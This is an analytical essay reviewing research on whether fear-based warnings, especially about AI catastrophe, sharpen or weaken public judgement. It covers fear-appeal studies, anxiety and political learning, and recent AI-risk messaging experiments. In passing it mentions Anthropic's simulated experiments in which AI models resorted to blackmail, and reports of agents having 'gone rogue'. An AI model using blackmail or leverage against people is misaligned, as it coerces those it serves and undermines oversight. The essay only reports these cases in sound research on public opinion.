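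Later reviews disagree about how often fear persuades people. Gerjo Kok and colleagues argued in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018) that confronting people with a threat changes their behaviour only under specific and rare circumstances. They think people may change as the message suggests if they believe they can deal with the threat, but become defensive if they doubt they can.

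*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (Limbu and Huhmann, 2024) reviewed 54 studies with more than 27,000 participants. Of the 38 that measured intentions to get vaccinated, 18 found that fear appeals significantly increased them, and four found negligible or negative effects. In the United States, 33% of results were positive, compared with 88% in China, so a conclusion from one country may not hold in another. Counting results this way is also crude, because a small study can easily miss a real effect.

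Some findings in this review do not fit Witte's model well. In one experiment, when people doubted that the vaccine was effective, messages about the harm of remaining unvaccinated worked better than messages about the benefits of vaccination. Under the model, we would expect people who see a threat and have little faith in the remedy to become defensive. But a message that mentions a loss does not necessarily frighten anyone, and 32 of the 54 studies relied on framing theory, which typically compares messages about losses with messages about gains.

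Only a few of the studies measured how people processed the messages. One found that people remembered more of a leaflet when it included a frightening picture. Another found that fear led people to think more about the message, which increased their intention to get vaccinated. Neither result shows whether frightened people could have spotted a bad argument for vaccination.

Research on fear appeals usually counts a message as successful when people accept its advice. That is reasonable for vaccines, since experts have established that they work, but acceptance is little evidence of how well people weighed the arguments. Fear combined with low efficacy, the sense that one can do little about a threat, is a clearer danger to judgement. Witte's model associates this combination with avoidance, and people who avoid a subject do not assess the arguments on either side. Forlini's complaint that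 Coxon alarmed people without telling them what to do describes this combination.

### Anxiety as an interruption

Political scientists have often taken a more favourable view of anxiety. *Anxiety in Democratic Life*, the first chapter of Albertson and Gadarian's book *Anxious Politics* (2015), describes George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen's influential affective intelligence theory, which holds that people have two emotional systems for dealing with politics. The disposition system governs habits, such as voting for the same party each time. The surveillance system produces anxiety when it detects something new or threatening.

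One theory holds that anxiety interrupts people's habits. Anxious people pay more attention to the news, look for information and base their decisions more on current facts than on party loyalty. An unsettling report about AI might lead someone who usually skips technology stories to read one. On this theory, people feel calm when their old habits seem good enough, and an anxious citizen may be a better judge than a calm one.

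Valentino, Hutchings and colleagues (2008) argued in *Is a Worried Citizen a Good Citizen?* that anxiety is unusual even among unpleasant emotions and should affect learning very differently from anger. An anxious person faces uncertainty and has a reason to find out more, whereas an angry person already knows whom to blame. Their study is one of several that associate anxiety with gains in political knowledge, and one of those that associate anger with less searching for information.

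Across many studies, emotion is only weakly related to political learning. In *The associations between discrete emotions and political learning*, Graf, Donath and colleagues combined results from 66 publications with more than 100,000 participants. People who felt stronger activating emotions, such as anger or enthusiasm, tended to learn more about politics or follow it more closely, but the significant overall correlations were only between 0.05 and 0.13. Even at 0.13, emotion would account for less than 2% of the differences between people. Anger stood out among the negative emotions, contrary to what the contrast with anxiety would suggest. The correlations also don't show whether the emotion or the interest in politics comes first, since people who already follow politics have more opportunities to get upset about it.

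In *A Meta‐Analytic Assessment of the Effects of Emotions on Political Information Search*, Funck and Lau (2024) found a weak but reliable link between anxiety and searching for information when people reported their own searching. The link disappeared when researchers measured what people actually looked at. Anxious people may remember their searches better, or feel that they ought to have searched. Funck and Lau also found little reliable evidence that emotions affect whether voters rely on shortcuts or on evidence, which is a serious problem for claims that anxiety makes people reason either more or less carefully.

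### What anxious citizens read and whom they trust

Even if anxious people look for more information, they may not choose a balanced selection. Albertson and Gadarian asked some participants to write down what worried them about immigration, then recorded which news stories they chose. They report in their final chapter, *Anxiety and Democratic Citizenship*, that worried participants chose more stories about immigration than other participants did and favoured stories that presented immigrants as a threat. They were also more likely to remember and agree with those stories.

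Suppose Ruth, worried about AI, reads six articles in an evening instead of her usual one, and five of them describe how AI could kill people. She has learnt more than usual but has seen very little criticism of these claims. Albertson and Gadarian suggest that people prefer threatening stories because such stories seem more useful for avoiding harm. Choosing stories for this reason is a sensible way to look for danger but a poor way to find out whether it is as great as it seems.

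Anxious Democrats and anxious Republicans were equally likely to pick threatening stories about immigration, but only the Republicans remembered them better and agreed with them more. Albertson and Gadarian therefore reject the idea that anxiety makes people set their party loyalties aside. Their finding also shows that people can read alarming material without being persuaded, though it does not show that the Democrats had better reasons for resisting than the Republicans had for agreeing.

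Anxiety also affected whom people trusted. People worried about smallpox or flu trusted doctors and federal health agencies more. People worried about immigration trusted Republicans more and Democrats less, whichever party they supported, apparently because the public thought Republicans could handle the issue better. Albertson and Gadarian argue that anxious people trust selectively, favoring those who seem able to protect them.

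This trust is wise only if the chosen protector knows what to do. It works well for smallpox, where medical expertise is easy to recognise. But Albertson and Gadarian also mention parents anxious about autism who trusted Andrew Wakefield, the doctor whose study linking autism to a childhood vaccine was later discredited. On AI, where experts disagree, an anxious person might trust Amodei more because he understands the technology or less because his company builds it. Anxiety gives her a reason to want a protector but does not help her decide whether he is reliable.

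In several of the studies, anxious people were also more likely to support policies that promised protection, even when the policies came from a party they normally opposed. After the September 2001 attacks, worry about terrorism increased support for President George W. Bush's policies, and few prominent Democrats at first offered an alternative. Albertson and Gadarian conclude that an anxious public is open to manipulation when nobody presents competing ways to deal with a threat. If people hear only one proposal after an AI warning, they may support it mainly because it is the only protection on offer.

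People were harder to persuade when they could tell that someone was trying to frighten them. Democrats who wrote down their own worries about immigration moved towards Republican policies, but Democrats who watched frightening political advertisements did not. Recognising an attempt at persuasion may protect people from a misleading message, but it may also lead them to reject a sound one because of who made it.

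### What seems to decide the direction

The studies disagree less if fear's effect on judgement depends on whether an argument is about the thing people fear. Someone waiting for a filling has little attention for an argument about sales tax, but has good reason to think about one on fluoride. A person frightened by an AI warning might likewise judge arguments about AI more carefully than usual and arguments about her pension less carefully. This does not explain all the results, because people with a chronic fear of cancer were worse at finding errors in messages about cancer.

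The intensity of fear may explain some of the remaining differences. Moderate worry could make a subject seem worth thinking about, while terror could make people accept anything that promises relief. The study of light bulbs found roughly this pattern, but no one knows how much fear is too much. Shen and Dillard (2014), in *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion*, argue that researchers know much less about fear appeals than they believe. When they reanalysed an earlier set of data, they found that each person's fear followed a curve, and that the shape of the curve predicted persuasion. Measuring each person's fear only once would not reveal that shape.

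The effect of offering a remedy is less clear. Witte's model implies that people stop listening to a warning unless they believe something can be done. But in Gleicher and Petty's experiment, frightened people read less carefully when an expert recommended a solution at the start. A serious threat followed by a confident remedy makes a warning most persuasive, but may therefore also make people examine the remedy least. An expert who wanted Ruth to keep thinking could describe several possible responses and the objections to each, though none of these experiments tested that approach.

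The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Frightened people can read more about a subject and still choose one-sided articles, or accept good advice without being able to recognise bad advice. So the finding that they report more searching doesn't contradict the finding that they rely on shortcuts. Only the studies that compared strong and weak arguments, or asked people to find errors, measured the ability to judge arguments at all directly.

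### How far the evidence reaches

Those studies are mostly more than twenty years old, and some were too small to detect even a large effect. In the Iowa clinic, individual ratings typically differed from their group's average by about 2 points. With that much variation, an experiment with 20 people in each of four groups would detect a narrowing of the gap from 2.0 to 0.5, as in the invented ratings, only about 40% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 56 people per group, or 224 in all. Small experiments with this design will often produce conflicting results by chance, and failing to find an effect of fear in one of them is weak evidence that there is none.

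It is also difficult to make a message more frightening without changing anything else about it. In a 1953 study of dental hygiene by Janis and Feshbach, the most frightening version was less persuasive than the mildest. But Rosenthal points out that the more frightening versions were also longer and had more pictures, more vivid language and more personal references, any of which might have put people off. She avoided this problem by using a rigged questionnaire to frighten people before they read the message, although real warnings usually frighten people through the message itself.

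The threats in these studies were mostly personal or familiar. A dental patient knows roughly what a drill feels like and will be in the chair within half an hour. Someone worried about heart disease can change her diet. Human extinction is unlike anything Ruth has experienced, and she could not prevent it alone. Her fear might be weaker than a patient's because the danger is abstract, or it might last much longer because no appointment will end it. Unlike participants in a laboratory session of an hour or so, Ruth can also return to an argument weeks later, when she is calmer.

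Finally, the messages in these experiments usually argued for only one side, so the researchers could not tell whether fear made people less attentive or more biased. Less attentive people would distinguish less between good and bad arguments, whichever side the arguments supported. Biased people might accept bad arguments that the danger is real while still finding the flaws in arguments that it isn't.

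## What messages about AI catastrophe have done to audiences

Since 2023, researchers have shown people headlines, articles, videos and talks about AI catastrophe, then asked what they thought. These studies concern the danger that worries Ruth, so their results don't have to be extrapolated to AI, as those about fillings and heart disease do. Most found that warnings raise people's estimates of the risk. We can learn less from them about how well people weighed the arguments, because the researchers usually asked for opinions and seldom for reasons.

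### An early test

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to inform the public about threats to human survival, ran one of the first tests. Its researcher Alexia Georgiadis showed 500 American and Dutch adults a video or a news article, such as a CNN clip of Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race (*Paper Summary*, Georgiadis, 2023). Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

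Georgiadis had no comparison group, so some people may have raised their estimates only because they could see what the survey was about. She also counted a message as effective for anyone whose estimate rose, and as having no effect on anyone whose estimate fell. Suppose 100 people guess at random both times, and 40 guess higher the second time and 40 lower. Her rule would count the message as effective for the 40 who guessed higher. The rule also treats a higher estimate as the right result, which makes sense only for a campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also looked for messages that would mobilise the public.

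### Reading one side

In a larger experiment in May 2024, funded by Georgia State University, about 830 Americans read an invented news article on how AI would improve health care, education, work and public safety. Almost 880 read one that predicted harm in the same areas, and 1,330 read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Compared with the definition, the alarming article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on daily life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while the favourable one raised them by 0.40. The alarming article also lowered support for further AI development by 0.67 points, and the favourable one raised it by 0.24.

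The two groups' expectations differed by 1.2 points after each reader had read about 400 words. Neither group saw the other article, so the experiment can't show how many readers would have changed their minds again if they had. Ruth might have moved back toward her earlier view after reading the second article, or she might have noticed what each one left out.

The alarming article had twice the effect of the favourable one, which fits Viscusi's finding that people give more weight to the more worrying of two accounts. But the alarming article dealt largely with surveillance, unfeeling robots and pupils who never learn to write, and warnings of extinction might have a different effect. The researchers also excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They did not screen people who saw only the definition in this way, so the groups may have differed in patience as well as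 in what they had read.

After reading the alarming article, people were also less inclined to think that science can overcome almost any problem, and more inclined to think that it replaces old problems with new ones. This doesn't look like growing dependence on scientists, although someone can doubt what science achieves and still believe whatever a particular scientist tells her about AI.

Another experiment, for an Oxford master's dissertation, compared articles about AI catastrophe that differed in tone. Its 1,200 American participants each read a frightening article, a hopeful one that emphasised efforts to reduce the danger, a mixture of the two, or no article. The frightening article raised perceptions of the risk most. Of its readers, 9% gave existential risk the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of people who read no article. The frightening article also received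 the lowest credibility ratings of the three.

The article that people trusted least had the largest effect on them. The dissertation's analysis suggests that fear raised their ratings while doubts about credibility lowered them. Some readers may have known that the article was exaggerating and been persuaded anyway. Others may have judged it well, discounting part of it and responding to the rest. Nobody asked them which claims they doubted, so their ratings are consistent with both explanations.

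Support for a federal AI regulator rose after all three articles, with no significant difference between them. The hopeful article seems to have worked partly by convincing people that regulation would be effective, which is the kind of efficacy Witte's model of fear appeals requires. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were also slightly more likely to say they would look for more information in the next six months, but nobody checked whether they did, or whether they intended to read critics. Funck and Lau found that anxious voters reported more searching than researchers could observe, which is a reason for caution about these stated intentions.

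### Whether extinction pushes out present harms

Lennard's complaint that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and military AI predates the 2026 warnings. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Researchers call this claim the distraction hypothesis. It concerns judgement as well as priorities, because someone who forgets about biased hiring software whenever she thinks about extinction is judging AI through one frame and overlooking other considerations.

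Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their predictions in advance. Participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

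The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on people's average ratings. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would probably have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance.

| What people rated | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
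|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated that measurement with more people, they found a small rise that could easily be due to chance. Judging by their figures, any true fall in the June experiment was probably smaller than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. People in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

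The 0.18 rise in the first experiment suggests the opposite. The affect heuristic would predict this, because a bad feeling about AI could make all its dangers seem greater. But a reader might also reason that a machine able to escape human control could spread misinformation too. In June the effect was smaller and no longer significant.

These results count against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry, which worrying about extinction uses up. They are weaker evidence about attention, because the questionnaire reminded everyone of present harms. Suppose Ruth spends a week reading about Coxon and never thinks about biased hiring software. If a pollster then asks her about the software, she may rate it as serious as ever, and the poll won't show that she was distracted from it. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes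 cautiously concluded that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

Critics also worry that existential risk crowds out other subjects in regulation and funding, which surveys of individuals cannot settle. A parliamentary committee with one day for AI may spend it on extinction even if every member still cares about discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves the question about regulation and funding open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

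The participants rated risks but did not assess any arguments about them. Hoes and Gilardi also measured belief in conspiracies and in falsehoods unrelated to AI, but the main text of their article gives no results for these measures. A rise in either after the extinction headlines would have been a more worrying sign about participants' judgement than a rise in concern.

### Wording and content

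When reporters wrote that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue", Mitchell objected that the real story was a company's security failure. Her objection assumes that describing a machine as a person affects what readers conclude. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 815 Americans. Most of them read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either chatbots or the systems that recommend products and films. Each text had two versions, one of which described AI in human terms. For example, that version stated that nobody fully understands how AI models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them.

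When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, 12 of their 13 measures favoured the conclusion that the wording had no meaningful effect. Three of those 12 measured blame. Participants read about cases in which an AI system had contributed to harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer wrong information, and ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility. Human-like language did not lead them to blame the AI more and the developer less. This is mildly good news about readers' judgement, although reading one neutral text is very different from seeing "rogue AI" in headlines for a week.

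To check that reading could change people's views at all, Hou and colleagues gave another 100 people extracts from three alarming articles: the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks, a New York Times report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail. They analysed the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test. The table compares their average change on five-point scales with the changes in the four groups that read neutral texts.

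| Topic | Change after the catastrophe articles | Change after the neutral texts |
|---|---|---|
| How positive AI's impact on society is | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| How much safety testing can achieve | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Agreement that humans could lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

For the first two topics, Hou and colleagues found very strong evidence that the catastrophe articles had changed people's views. They called the result for loss of control inconclusive because they looked only at how the catastrophe readers' own answers changed. But they had asked different questions before and after the reading, and people found the later ones harder to agree with. They first asked whether AI can influence people's opinions, and later whether humans might be unable to turn off an advanced AI. Agreement fell in every group, but least among those who had read about catastrophe.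 The articles therefore probably made people more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been, though the researchers did not test this difference between groups.

People's expectations about AI replacing human workers hardly changed after they read the catastrophe articles, which suggests that they responded to what the articles covered and did not simply become gloomy about AI. Their lower opinion of safety testing could be a reasonable response to learning that models from several companies had behaved badly in Anthropic's experiments. It could also be an overreaction, because the experiments were artificial simulations that Anthropic had designed to provoke bad behaviour.

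The reading test cannot show which it was. One question was about the kind of experiments Anthropic had run, and another was about how Hinton consoles himself for his part in developing AI. A reader could answer both correctly without knowing whether simulated blackmail is good evidence of a danger to humanity. Hou and colleagues used the test only to exclude people who had not read carefully.

Participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot, before and after reading. After the catastrophe articles, people described the chatbot in more human terms. This offers some support for the claim that listeners pick up their vocabulary from the people who warn them, but the second conversation differed from the first and may have invited such language.

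Georgiadis, Hoes and Gilardi, and Hou et al. all recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. A commenter on *Paper Summary* warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology, which reduces this problem.

### An evening at Harvard

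In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's opinions changed. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections he had gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that chatbots learn from human writing and may therefore be better at understanding human values. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

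The speaker co-wrote the study of his own talk with the moderator. The polling was anonymous and the paper discloses its limitations, but neither man was a neutral judge of why people had changed their minds.

The audience was also unusual. About 180 people chose to attend an evening event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 89 of them completed the survey before and after it. Before Soares spoke, they put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% on average, assuming that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. That was about three times the average in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, though that survey's question did not include this assumption. 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement.

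Participants chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate averages. The average estimate rose by about 6 points, to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70% because the middle answer moved up by only one range. Most participants (54 of 89) chose the same range both times.

The changes varied with how much people said they had already heard or read about the arguments. The table omits one person who had heard nothing.

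| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

Among the 15 people who knew only a little, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. The average increase among those who raised them was about 20 points, or one range in the middle of the scale. This group also gained the most confidence, an average of 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole audience.

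### Learning or suggestion

Kestin and Soares describe these changes as belief updating. On this reading, the newcomers' estimates moved most because they were hearing a serious argument for the first time. They found it stronger than they had expected, so they raised their estimates, and they felt surer because they now had reasons. The experts already knew the arguments, so they had little reason to change their estimates, and two of them may have found Kestin's objections persuasive.

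The same numbers also fit a less flattering explanation, that newcomers may have been swayed by the author's confidence, the prestige of Harvard or the mood of a room in which almost everyone already agreed. People feel surer when an impressive speaker has told them what to think, whether or not his reasons are good. Newcomers knew the least, so they were the least able to resist someone who had spent years preparing his case. Experts would resist because they knew its weak points.

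Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and they take this as a sign of updating. But the correlation was only 0.29, and suggestion would also produce it. Learning can also reduce confidence, because someone who spends an hour on a disputed question may find it more complicated than she thought and sensibly become less certain. The survey's highest confidence rating was for a "firm, unchangeable view", and an hour of open-minded enquiry should not lead to that.

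One result fits poorly with the simplest version of the learning account. People with different levels of familiarity gave similar estimates before the event, but afterwards those who had known less tended to give higher estimates than those who had known more. If the newcomers had merely caught up on arguments the others already knew, they would have no obvious reason to end up more alarmed. Perhaps they had started from a similar number for worse reasons, such as half-remembered films, or perhaps knowing the subject for longer dulls people's response to a real danger. The newcomers might also have lowered their estimates again after reading a few critics, but nobody surveyed them later to find out.

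Even the pattern in the table is uncertain, because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People impressed by the talk might have decided afterwards that they had known very little, while people unmoved by it might have said they had heard it all before. Either reaction would make newcomers seem more persuadable than they were.

The ten experts also chose that label themselves, and two people moving down is no evidence of a trend. None of them moved up, which is slightly more informative. If they had been as likely to move up as the people who had heard "a great deal", there would have been only about a one in twelve chance that none of the ten did.

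A reasonable listener should also consider the occasion for a talk. Ruth would already know that an author promoting a book would speak with conviction, so his conviction should hardly change her view. She should instead adjust it according to how much better or worse his arguments are than she expected.

To separate learning from suggestion, researchers would have to vary the quality of the arguments, as in the fluoride experiment. They could show one group of newcomers a recording of the Harvard talk and another group a version in which Soares spoke just as confidently but made obvious mistakes. The Harvard audience heard only one version, and there was no comparison group that did not hear the talk.

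Familiarity with AI itself may have a different effect from familiarity with the arguments. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* describes an experiment in which 170 Americans read about either social networks for AI agents or human-centred uses of AI. Reading about the social networks made participants see AI as more of an existential threat, mainly if they used AI tools heavily. Using a chatbot every day may show someone how capable it is without teaching her any of the objections to Soares's argument.

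### When someone argues back

Kestin raised objections at Harvard but was not trying to defeat Soares, whereas an earlier audience heard from committed opponents. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* recounts the Munk Debate of 22 June 2023, in which Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research posed an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it did not. LeCun had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, so the audience could not settle the question by comparing the speakers' awards.

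Before a debate about existential risk from AI, 67% of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark. The sceptics had gained 4% of the vote by the end, according to Global Nerdy, a technology blog. A commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* pointed out that the voting system had failed, so some people may never have cast their second vote and the shift might mean nothing. The commenter also noted that 92% of the audience had said at the start that they could change their minds.

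So an audience that heard from both sides barely changed its views, while many of the newcomers who heard mainly from Soares moved towards his view. But the debate doesn't settle which account of Harvard is right. Good arguments on each side might have cancelled out, or the authority of the two opposing Turing Award winners might have.

Written arguments remove some of the speaker's influence. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a "small and scrappy" four-round poll of the American public about individual arguments for AI risk. The poll comes closest to testing whether people can tell strong arguments about AI from weak ones. On average, people rated every argument between 2 and 3 for how compelling it was, including a control argument that the researchers considered one of the worst. But the arguments that the researchers thought weakest were also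 roughly the ones that did least to raise people's estimates of the risk. If the researchers' opinion of the arguments was sound, people may have responded to quality more than their ratings suggest. The argument that experts are worried did worst of all.

A commenter on the AI Impacts page about the poll observed that adding counterarguments reversed the direction in which people's estimates moved. The commenter suspected that any counterargument would do this, regardless of its quality, and suggested following each one with a reply. If that is right, many people were responding to whichever side had spoken last. The counterarguments may also have been better than the arguments they answered. The researchers did not vary the quality of the counterarguments, so we cannot tell from the poll which explanation is right.

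### Signs of judgement in these studies

All the studies measured opinions. None tested how people assess a new claim from whoever had warned them, such as a claim that a particular law would make AI safer. Several measured something close to, but not the same as, one of the other signs of stronger or weaker judgement.

| Study | Sensitivity to argument quality | Search for opposing information | Confidence that matches knowledge | Resistance to a counter-frame | Assessing a new claim from the same source |
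|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgiadis | No | No | No | No | No |
| Articles on AI's benefits or harms, May 2024 | No | No | No | No: each person read one side | No |
| Oxford dissertation | No: credibility ratings only | Partly: intention to seek information of any kind | No | No | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hou and colleagues | No | No | Partly: recall of the text, but not confidence | No | No |
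| Kestin and Soares | No | No | Partly: confidence, but not knowledge | No | No |
| Munk Debate | No | No | No | Partly: both sides spoke before the second vote | No |
| AI Impacts | Partly: several arguments of differing quality | No | No | Partly: counterarguments in some rounds | No |

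## Whether audiences follow the speaker or the argument

The newcomers at Harvard heard one confident author make one case, so nobody can tell whether the author or the case persuaded them. To find out, a researcher has to vary the speaker and the arguments separately. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) did this with about 200 students at the University of Massachusetts. They read an interview with a university administrator who argued for something most students opposed, such as sleeping much less than eight hours a night. He gave either two arguments or six, and he either praised undergraduates as responsible and mature or called them irresponsible and immature.

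Students received either two or six arguments from an administrator who was either polite or rude. Some expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, while others expected to discuss a different one. Those expecting the same topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's rudeness made no difference. Those expecting a different topic were persuaded more by the polite administrator than by the rude one, and the four extra arguments made no difference.

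Chaiken's explanation was that people examine a message's arguments carefully when they need to be right, and otherwise rely on shortcuts such as agreeing with people they like. By that account, Ruth would read an article about AI more carefully if she had to explain the school's AI policy to parents on Friday.

The number of arguments is only a rough measure of their quality, so an involved student might have just counted six reasons and concluded that the case was good. But Chaiken cites a 1979 experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo in which the strength of the arguments also mattered more to involved people than to others, which suggests that they were doing more than counting.

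About ten days later, a caller pretending to run a campus survey asked the students for their opinions again. Opinion changes that came from the arguments had lasted better than those that came from liking the speaker. Chaiken had expected this, because someone who accepts a view for its reasons still has those reasons after forgetting who gave them.

### Alarmed but busy

Many people seem to think AI might be deadly but give it little attention. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but more than nine in ten of them (25% of all respondents) left AI out of their two most important issues.

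Under Chaiken's theory, people should read warnings about AI closely, because a threat to everyone's life is personally important. But one voter can do little about AI, rarely has to defend her opinion of it, and would need hours to work through the arguments. If lack of time matters more than personal importance, most people will judge a warning by who gives it, and the warning's effect will fade within weeks unless someone repeats it. People who like different speakers will also disagree with one another.

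### The same words from different people

Two large recent experiments do not support the prediction about speakers. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read either a short text about AI and the environment or nothing. The text described either benefits, such as saving energy in buildings, or drawbacks, such as using as much electricity as some countries, and came from either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The table shows how much each version changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing.

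| Text | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Costs | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the messenger altered the effect by at most about 2 points, compared with about 50 points for changing the content. Brodeur and colleagues also measured many other outcomes, and the messenger affected only one of them, the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge.

However, the contrast between the messengers was mild. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientific authority. Few readers had a reason to dislike either messenger, whereas many people have strong opinions about Elon Musk.

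Participants who read any of the texts rated themselves as less well informed about AI and the environment than people who read nothing, by roughly 4 to 5 points out of 100. This may reflect better judgement, but one short, one-sided text had also just shifted their views by 20 or 30 points. The text about AI's energy use even lowered their expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, as the affect heuristic would predict.

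In the second experiment, reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Support rose about 1 point less with the AI label than with the human one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Most participants noticed and believed the labels.

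Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views, to give the messages a chance to persuade. Both labels described the author as an expert. The messages also cited expert endorsements, so even readers who saw no label saw a source cue.

These results don't show that participants weighed the arguments. Neither team compared good arguments with bad ones, so someone who believes whatever she reads would give the same results as someone who assesses every reason. A good judge would also sometimes consider the speaker, because a warning is weaker evidence if the speaker would have given it whether or not it was true.

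### When experts agree

A list of signatories shows listeners the views of many speakers at once. Sander van der Linden and colleagues developed the gateway belief model, which describes how such information might persuade people, in research on climate change. Suppose Tom thinks that about 60% of climate scientists believe humans are warming the planet, then reads that 97% do. In this model, he raises his estimate of their agreement, and this "gateway" belief makes him surer that the warming is real and more worried about it. His worry then makes him readier to support action.

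*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applies the model to AI. In two experiments, messages about scientific agreement increased people's support for AI. The same method can therefore be used to promote AI as well as to warn about it.

Someone who changes her mind this way has learnt what experts think but not why. Relying on them can be reasonable if they really do agree and are reliable. But Field's survey showed that experts are divided on extinction from AI, so nobody can honestly quote a consensus figure like 97%.

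Vague claims about experts may also persuade less than the model suggests. In the AI Impacts poll, the argument that experts are worried did worst. It included no figure to correct people's estimate of how many experts agreed. That might explain the difference, although the poll was too small and informal to confirm it.

### Why some people rejected the 2023 statement

The Center for AI Safety's statement showed that many experts agreed, but not what share of the field they represented. In a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans accepted the statement and 26% rejected it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up in which 342 people who disagreed explained their answers, some giving more than one reason.

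| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not dangerous yet | 22% |
| People will control AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

Almost all these reasons concern what the statement claimed, and only the last comes close to criticising its signatories. One respondent thought "these people" watched too many films. But the question asked about the statement, not its signatories. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may invent reasons for opinions they already hold on other grounds.

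Many respondents objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." The signatories had used the comparison to show the scale of the danger, but these readers disagreed because of it. Some of them might still have supported efforts to make AI safer. They had examined the comparison, as someone with independent judgement would, whether or not they were right about the risk.

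Other answers showed less careful thought. Many of those who said that AI was not yet dangerous concluded that nobody needed to worry now, but did not explain why preparations could wait. Several believed that a machine can only do what its programmers tell it. One person admitted to not fully understanding AI and wondered why nobody could simply shut down a dangerous system. But this person's confidence matched their knowledge, and they had identified a question whose answer might change their mind.

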